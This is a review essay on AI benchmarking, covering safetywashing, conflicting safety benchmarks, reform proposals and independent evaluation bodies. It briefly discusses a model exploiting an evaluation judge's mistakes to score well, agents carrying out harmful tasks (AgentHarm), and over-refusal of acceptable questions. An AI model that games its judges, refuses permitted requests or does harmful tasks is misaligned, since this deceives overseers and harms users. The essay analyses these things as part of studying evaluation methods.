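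A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure something relevant to safety. A model that knows more medicine may give less dangerous advice, and a hospital would want to know this whatever the reason. The correlation is also calculated across different models. If a developer applies a safety technique to one model and its score rises while its capability stays the same, the technique has probably worked. Ren and colleagues' advice to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve is sensible for a researcher choosing a project, but a buyer has no reason to follow it.

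A low correlation with capability is not evidence that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation may mean much the same as a strongly positive one. WMDP, for example, ranks models in almost exactly the reverse order of capability, which suggests that it mostly measures scientific knowledge and gives lower scores to models that have more of it. Ren and colleagues nevertheless regard it as safe from safetywashing, because bigger models do worse on it.

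The choice of metric can also create a correlation. Ren and colleagues compared two ways to measure whether a model's stated confidence matches its results. Calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy on MMLU, but another measure, the Brier score, had one of 0.96. The Brier score can be split into two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of a(1 − a)

where a is the share of answers that are right at a given level of stated confidence. Lower is better. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are about 0.05 and 0.24. Someone who ranked them by Brier score would be rewarding the first model for its accuracy.

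### Later tests of the finding

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly confirmed the result with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of them usable. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same quality, though the correlations were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models from both before and after October 2024.

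One of their examples is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. A typical question says that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the man may be biased or may just reason badly, and you can't tell which from the accuracy score. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias result in companies' recent model releases, so a company may report good reasoning as evidence of fairness.

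They also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked models in quite different orders. Ren and colleagues had not looked for this. Some of these benchmarks may be poor tests, or "bias" may cover several qualities that don't correlate.

All such correlations call for caution because they depend heavily on which models the researchers include, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. In R-Judge, one of the tests they used, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and says which were unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score among the first nine models, but 0.16 among 20. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another safety test, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared with 18. Ren and colleagues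 used 26 models, which is still few. Even if the models were independent, their correlation of 0.62 for Chatbot Arena would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

### Conflicting words, repeated work and results that do not add up

Burden and colleagues point out that regulators and developers use "capability evaluation" for tests of whether a system is safe to release, while businesses use it for tests of whether a system can do a job. The two groups can therefore read the same result in opposite ways. If a model breaks into a practice computer network in 5 of 100 attempts, a regulator learns that it has a dangerous ability, while a security company looking to buy it learns that it usually fails. The EU AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring a model's capabilities, in Article 51, and for finding the risks it poses, in Article 55. A developer who used one standard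 benchmark for both purposes could satisfy the first but miss most of the risks.

Other terms are just as loosely defined. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some people use "AI evaluation" to mean benchmarking alone. "Evals" can mean only automated tests, or also red-teaming and studies with human participants. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) says a capability evaluation may serve to compare systems, track progress, estimate risks or predict future behaviour. A reader who sees only that a model "passed its evaluations" cannot tell which kind of evaluation it passed.

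Gehrmann gives an example of repeated work. A benchmark for reward models tested whether they could identify which of two translations people had rated higher. Large language models struggled with the harder cases, and the benchmark's makers concluded that the field needed more sophisticated methods. They had not tried any of the programs that translation researchers already used for this purpose. Gehrmann tested one from 2022, CometKiwi, which is tiny by current standards. It was right 86% of the time on translations from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, and 68% of the time from English into German, compared with 61%. It did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so it could not replace larger models for every language pair. But testing it would have shown the makers that a small existing program could already solve part of their problem.

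Researchers can also repeat known mistakes. R-Judge's main metric is F1, which does not directly count harmless cases that are correctly identified. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Statisticians had described this weakness in F1 by 2014, ten years before R-Judge appeared. R-Judge's developers may have overlooked it, which can happen in any field, so the case is only weak evidence that isolation caused the mistake.

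The most serious consequence of fragmentation is that people cannot combine results from different benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. Agreement between the resulting rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives no evidence that the benchmarks agree on which models are safer. The paper also found that the 40 benchmarks covered many of the same risks but left robustness almost untested.

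In Wang and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but the worst of them at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well through incompetence. Neither test is wrong, since they measure different behaviour, but a ranking that averaged the two would be of little use to a buyer.

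*Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that different testing software gives different scores for nominally the same evaluation, and that people store the results in incompatible formats. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, concludes that the number of benchmarks has grown faster than agreement on what their metrics mean. A regulator trying to find out whether models had become safer over two years would first have to work out which figures it could compare.

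### The case for division

Different questions need different methods, so some division is useful. Burden and colleagues contrast a company building a self-driving car, which needs worst-case guarantees, with one that sorts pictures of pets and can rely on average performance. Using the same method for both would either waste the second company's money or endanger the first company's passengers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that separate communities can pursue independent lines of research that a forced merger might dilute, although they favour more joint work on shared problems.

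Separation can also protect a test. Gehrmann wants closer contact between metrics and reward models but accepts that they should stay apart in some respects, because of Goodhart's law. If developers train a model to score well with a particular judge and then evaluate it with the same judge, the model may score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes. An evaluator who built a judge independently would be more likely to notice the problem.

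Independent tests are also more convincing when they agree. Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models give in to harmful requests under pressure, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. Both tests concern obedience to harmful requests, so their scores should agree. The correlation gives developers more reason to trust either test as a measure of that obedience, though not of safety in general.

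These arguments justify separate methods, but not ignoring other people's results. The translation benchmark could have kept its own design and still included a test of an existing program. Researchers could reduce most of the problems above, without merging their fields, by defining their terms and testing the obvious alternatives from neighbouring fields.

### Can a monoculture be fragmented?

Koch and Peterson call AI research a monoculture, while Burden and colleagues call its evaluation fragmented. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Koch and Peterson mainly describe how researchers build systems and which scores get them published, while Burden and colleagues describe all the ways people test systems, including many that have little influence on publication. Groups can also use different methods to test the same kind of system. In Burden and colleagues' collection,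 for example, both evals and exploratory studies dealt almost exclusively with large language models.

AI evaluation seems to have one large paradigm with a good deal of internal agreement on methods, and several smaller ones that are internally divided. The large one is performance evaluation, where Desai and colleagues found that tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked models so similarly that the two could not be told apart. Safety evaluation is more divided. Li and colleagues found that agent-safety benchmarks mostly use simulated environments, but make inconsistent assumptions about the threat and use incompatible metrics. Cognitive evaluation may be divided too, since Burden and colleagues say that exploratory studies tend to rely on a few specially made tests, which makes their findings hard to combine.

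Some habits also cross the boundaries, especially the use of language models to mark answers. In Desai and colleagues' data, two benchmarks' agreement was better predicted by whether they used the same scoring format than by whether they tested the same quality. Benchmarks marked by a language model mostly formed their own group. If many evaluators rely on the same few models as markers, they could share the same errors without reading each other's papers. Shared markers do not seem to explain the agreement Wang and colleagues found. Both of their tests used OpenAI models as markers, but the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 when they replaced the AgentHarm score with a Google model's count of refusals.

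## Which reforms of evaluation have been tried, and do they work?

Some reformers want better-made benchmarks, and others want fairer comparisons between models, tests that cover more than task performance, or new institutions to pay for tests and check them. The proposals for fairer comparison have the best experimental evidence, while nobody has yet tried most of the institutional ones.

### Checklists for benchmark makers

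*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark, drawn from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. Fourteen concern design, such as whether the makers define the ability they are testing and explain how to interpret the score. Eleven concern the code and data, 18 the documentation and 3 the maintenance. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its makers only mention the issue and 0 otherwise. The team considers an average of 10 reasonably good.

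At least two of the authors assessed each of 24 benchmarks. The average scores were 10.7 for design and 10.1 for documentation, but only 6.1 for code and data. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and four had a script for only some of them. Fourteen neither tested the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty, so readers could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance. MMLU had the lowest score, 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

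The criteria all have equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as defining the ability the benchmark tests. Reuel and colleagues admit that a maker could raise a benchmark's score by meeting the easy criteria, though they think this would still improve the benchmark. They did not assess construct validity, so a well-documented benchmark could score well even if it doesn't measure what it is meant to.

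The checklist by Bean and colleagues deals with validity directly. It tells benchmark makers to:

- define the quality they want to measure, including what they leave out
- keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score
- choose items that represent the whole task
- explain the limits of any data they reuse
- prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items private
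- compare models with proper statistics
- analyse the mistakes that models make
- justify the claim that the test measures the quality

Bean and colleagues tried the checklist on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its makers had written new problems and tested models several times, but they had not analysed the models' errors. Bean and colleagues also recommend letting a model answer with an expression that the scoring program calculates. In the problem about the baker's rolls, "6 × 12 − 50" would earn full marks, so arithmetic slips would no longer lower a score that is supposed to measure reasoning.

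Benchmark makers bear most of the cost. Adding a contact address takes minutes, but analysing errors and hiring experts can be expensive. Reuel and colleagues warn that expecting expert involvement may favour researchers with money and connections.

Neither study can show whether later benchmarks improved, since Reuel and colleagues assessed tests that already existed and Bean and colleagues covered papers only up to 2024. Some recent benchmark makers follow parts of the advice. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions, and its official leaderboard gives margins of error, but the organisers might have done both without a checklist. Bean and colleagues want makers to publish a completed checklist with reasons for anything they skipped. If conferences required this, researchers could compare benchmarks published before and after the rule, ideally using reviewers who did not know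 which were which.

### Giving every model the same practice

To correct for uneven preparation, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed training every model a little further (fine-tuning it) on the same task-related examples before testing it. Suppose model A scores 70 and model B scores 60 as released, but after this fine-tuning A scores 75 and B scores 85. A's initial lead came from better preparation, even though B had more potential.

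Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 open-weight models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 versions. They then compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order without the training and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a question-answering test, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

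This is strong evidence that uneven preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, although the team excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning went wrong, for example because it failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. Agreement between rankings does not make the tests valid. After fine-tuning, question-answering tests agreed with commonsense tests (0.81) almost as well as with one another (0.83), and a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this factor as the model's potential, and it rises with the computing power used in training. The factor helps a company choose a model to adapt, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model suits one kind of work better than another. Zhang and colleagues accept that someone who will use a model as released still needs the ordinary score.

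The result can also depend on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset.

Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. Training on that question teaches the model the format. The model then answers each test question repeatedly, and further training rewards it for giving its most frequent answer. Changing the example question changed accuracy by less than a point. Although the model trains on the test questions, it never sees the correct answers. When Wang and Heckel trained models on only half of the test questions, the models scored nearly the same on both halves.

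They then used the method to check published claims about improved reasoning. Other researchers had further trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B in various ways, and their versions beat the original by about 27 points on average. After every version received the same preparation, the lead almost disappeared. One version that had learned from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a clear advantage. Much of the reported progress therefore probably came from familiarity with the task, at least for this family of models.

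Evaluators have to pay to train every model on every task. Zhang and colleagues hope to avoid some of this cost by using fewer benchmarks, since different benchmarks rank the models similarly. They used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their commercial models. The method therefore works for researchers comparing small open models, but is much harder to use on the products most buyers are choosing between.

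### Benchmarks that change

A fixed set of questions gets less useful as models learn it. According to *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, scores on MMLU and GSM8K drop sharply when testers reorder the answers, reword the questions or add distracting material. One remedy is a dynamic benchmark. In a common design, people find examples that the current model gets wrong and add them to the data, and developers train the next model on the enlarged set.

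Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) that this process can stall after three rounds. They assume that developers can always train a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data, and that people can find the model's mistakes. If the starting data are similar enough to the cases that matter, a majority vote among the first three models has an error rate of roughly ε². If ε is 5%, that is about 0.25%, ignoring constant factors.

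Further rounds may not help, because each old batch of examples becomes a smaller share of the data. With 20 equal batches, a model could get one entire batch wrong and still have an error rate of only 5%, so it could lose an ability that earlier models had.

Wrong labels make things worse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, and a model gets only 10 examples wrong, all of them correctly labelled. People looking for its mistakes will find 30 answers that disagree with the labels, but in 20 of these cases the label is wrong. If they add all 30 examples to the benchmark, two-thirds of the additions will have wrong labels. The selection of questions for Humanity's Last Exam similarly favoured those with wrong answer keys.

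Shirali and colleagues also describe a layered design, which runs several of these processes and combines their models. It can reduce the error to about ε³, or 0.0125% in the example, but the organisers would have to collect far more data and coordinate the teams.

The proof shows only that progress can stall, though simulations on two popular datasets also ran into the limit. It applies when developers train on the new examples, so it is not an argument against replacing old test questions with new ones, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. Replacing questions does make this year's scores harder to compare with last year's. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* recommends generating the questions by computer, which is easy for arithmetic but difficult for anything that needs an expert to check the answer.

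### Wider measures

Stanford researchers released HELM in 2022 with seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They calculated that earlier evaluations had covered an average of 17.9% of HELM's core tasks per model, and they made testing more even by raising this to 96%. Companies still reported results selectively in their 2025 launch announcements.

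*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026, *Issues in Science and Technology*) also favours several separate metrics. For hiring software, it suggests measuring separately whether the software identifies suitable candidates, selects different groups at equal rates and works on applicants from other places or periods. A single score could hide that a gain in accuracy had disadvantaged one group. The evaluator has to pay for the extra tests, and somebody still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

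Reporting more metrics does not help people whose concerns nobody thought to measure. WinoQueer (2023), a test of bias against LGBTQ+ people, surveyed that community about harmful stereotypes, turned the answers into pairs of sentences, and checked whether language models assigned a higher probability to the harmful version. Most models showed considerable bias. Further training on social media posts by community members reduced it more than training on news articles about the community. People with direct experience can therefore supply material that developers can use. The study doesn't show that a better score leads to less harm, and the people who answer a survey may not represent everyone affected.

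Gasser and colleagues propose involving affected people throughout a system's use. In their example, engineers, independent researchers and user communities would regularly review a platform that promotes whatever keeps users scrolling, asking who is being harmed and what would count as failure. The platform would presumably have to pay for these reviews. The proposal is reasonable, but it leaves open who decides when the groups disagree.

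### Trials with people

Testing a model alone can badly overestimate how much it helps its users. Bean also led a randomised trial, *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), in which 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever sources they liked. By themselves, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

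The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may communicate better with patients. But a health service that had relied on the 94.9% figure would have expected a benefit that its patients did not get. Such trials are slow and expensive because researchers have to recruit and pay participants. Developers may also have replaced the model before the results appear. The trials make most sense for products that could do serious harm, where the developer or a large buyer can afford them.

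Other evaluators put AI systems to work on real jobs. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes the Remote Labor Index, which takes projects from freelancing websites and has people compare the AI's work with a human's. It also describes Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. A café tests many abilities at once, but two systems can't run the same café in the same month, so its profits may depend as much on its location as on the AI. Epoch AI expects more tests of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies. In *rip classic benchmarks*, it acknowledges that tests that are longer or harder to grade take more time and money to build than the old question sets.

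### Public money and independent checks

Esposito and Zhang predict a shortfall in private spending on tests, and it could be large. Suppose that spending an amount I on a test produces benefits worth 20√I. The benefits exceed the cost by the most when the maker spends 100, but a maker who receives only 30% of the benefits does best by spending 9.

Esposito and Zhang therefore want public or quasi-public funding, independent governance and a regularly renewed pool of secret questions. The questions would stay secret because developers can train on published ones, but the rules for choosing and marking them would be published so that outsiders can check the work. FrontierMath shows why independent governance matters, because one of the companies being tested had access to its otherwise secret questions. Taxpayers would bear much of the cost, and Esposito and Zhang do not say how large it should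 be.

An observatory for benchmarks would monitor whether existing tests still work. Two groups have made modest starts. Reuel and colleagues publish their assessments on a website where users can dispute them, and in July 2026 Epoch AI was hiring a researcher to write critiques of benchmarks. Neither group can stop developers from advertising a bad test.

Gasser and colleagues propose a body with a stronger mandate. They want to replace "oversight as control" with "oversight as inquiry", in which regulators keep asking whether they can still trust their measurements. The body would mainly evaluate evaluations, looking for sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best systems, contamination, and benchmark gains that do not appear in real use. Benchmarks would have sunset clauses and expire unless somebody showed that they still worked. Several evaluators with different incentives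 would check the results.

Gasser and colleagues compare the problem to the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror passed its tests before launch because the testing equipment was faulty. An independent check would probably have caught the error. They also cite a March 2026 report by the US standards agency NIST, which found that monitoring of AI systems after release remains underdeveloped. Without it, nobody can tell whether the tests before release predicted how the systems behave in use.

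Gasser and colleagues' case for an independent body is better than their account of the problem. They write that models adapt during testing without human intervention, but running a benchmark does not normally change a model. Somebody has to decide to train on the results or on similar tasks. They also treat the decay of every metric as inevitable, although ImageNet's rankings remained useful for years. Regular checks would still be worthwhile, because regulators cannot know in advance which tests will last. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that such a check can lead a developer to abandon a popular test. An independent body could run such audits without a commercial interest in the result, but Gasser and colleagues leave its exact form and incentives to other scholars.

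### Protection for research that cannot compete on scores

Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to judge papers by several standards in parallel. Suppose one paper gets 9 out of 10 for novelty and 3 for benchmark results, while another gets 7 for both. A conference that averages the scores would rank the second higher, but one that accepts the best papers on each standard may publish both. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already does something similar by not requiring papers to be novel or to improve on a benchmark.

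Lotfi and colleagues suggest choosing partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit, so that reviewers' shared preference for high scores does not decide every case. Some research funders already use such lotteries. Lotfi and colleagues also propose long-term funding and separate venues for work on questions the field cannot yet measure.

The evidence for these ideas is mostly indirect. Lotfi and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which scientists who communicate less take longer to agree but are more likely to reach the right answer. The model supports keeping some research communities separate, but it does not show that a protected venue would produce better AI. A conference could test this by reserving some of its places for a few years and tracking what became of the papers. That would cost little, whereas long-term funding would use government or foundation money that could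 otherwise support work with more predictable results.

### Do several standards weaken accountability?

With more standards to choose from, developers can more easily find one that makes their system look good. If five equally good systems compete on ten unrelated metrics, each system has an 89% chance of coming first on at least one. Companies already choose which benchmarks to advertise in their launch announcements.

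The objection also applies to research. Lotfi and colleagues reply that protected work must still show excellence by some standard, and that funding should last for a limited time, followed by a review of the results. These conditions are not enough if researchers can choose the standard after they see their results. They should have to name it when they apply for funding, and the funder should use it in the review.

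For products, the danger comes mainly from letting developers choose which results to report. A regulator or large buyer can prevent this by fixing the list of metrics in advance, requiring every result and setting a minimum score for each metric. It is then harder to satisfy several metrics than one. China's rules for chatbots work this way, with one limit on answering forbidden questions and another on refusing acceptable ones.

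When minimums conflict, as some definitions of fairness do, no system can meet them all. The regulator then has to decide which one to relax and should publish that decision before it sees any company's results.
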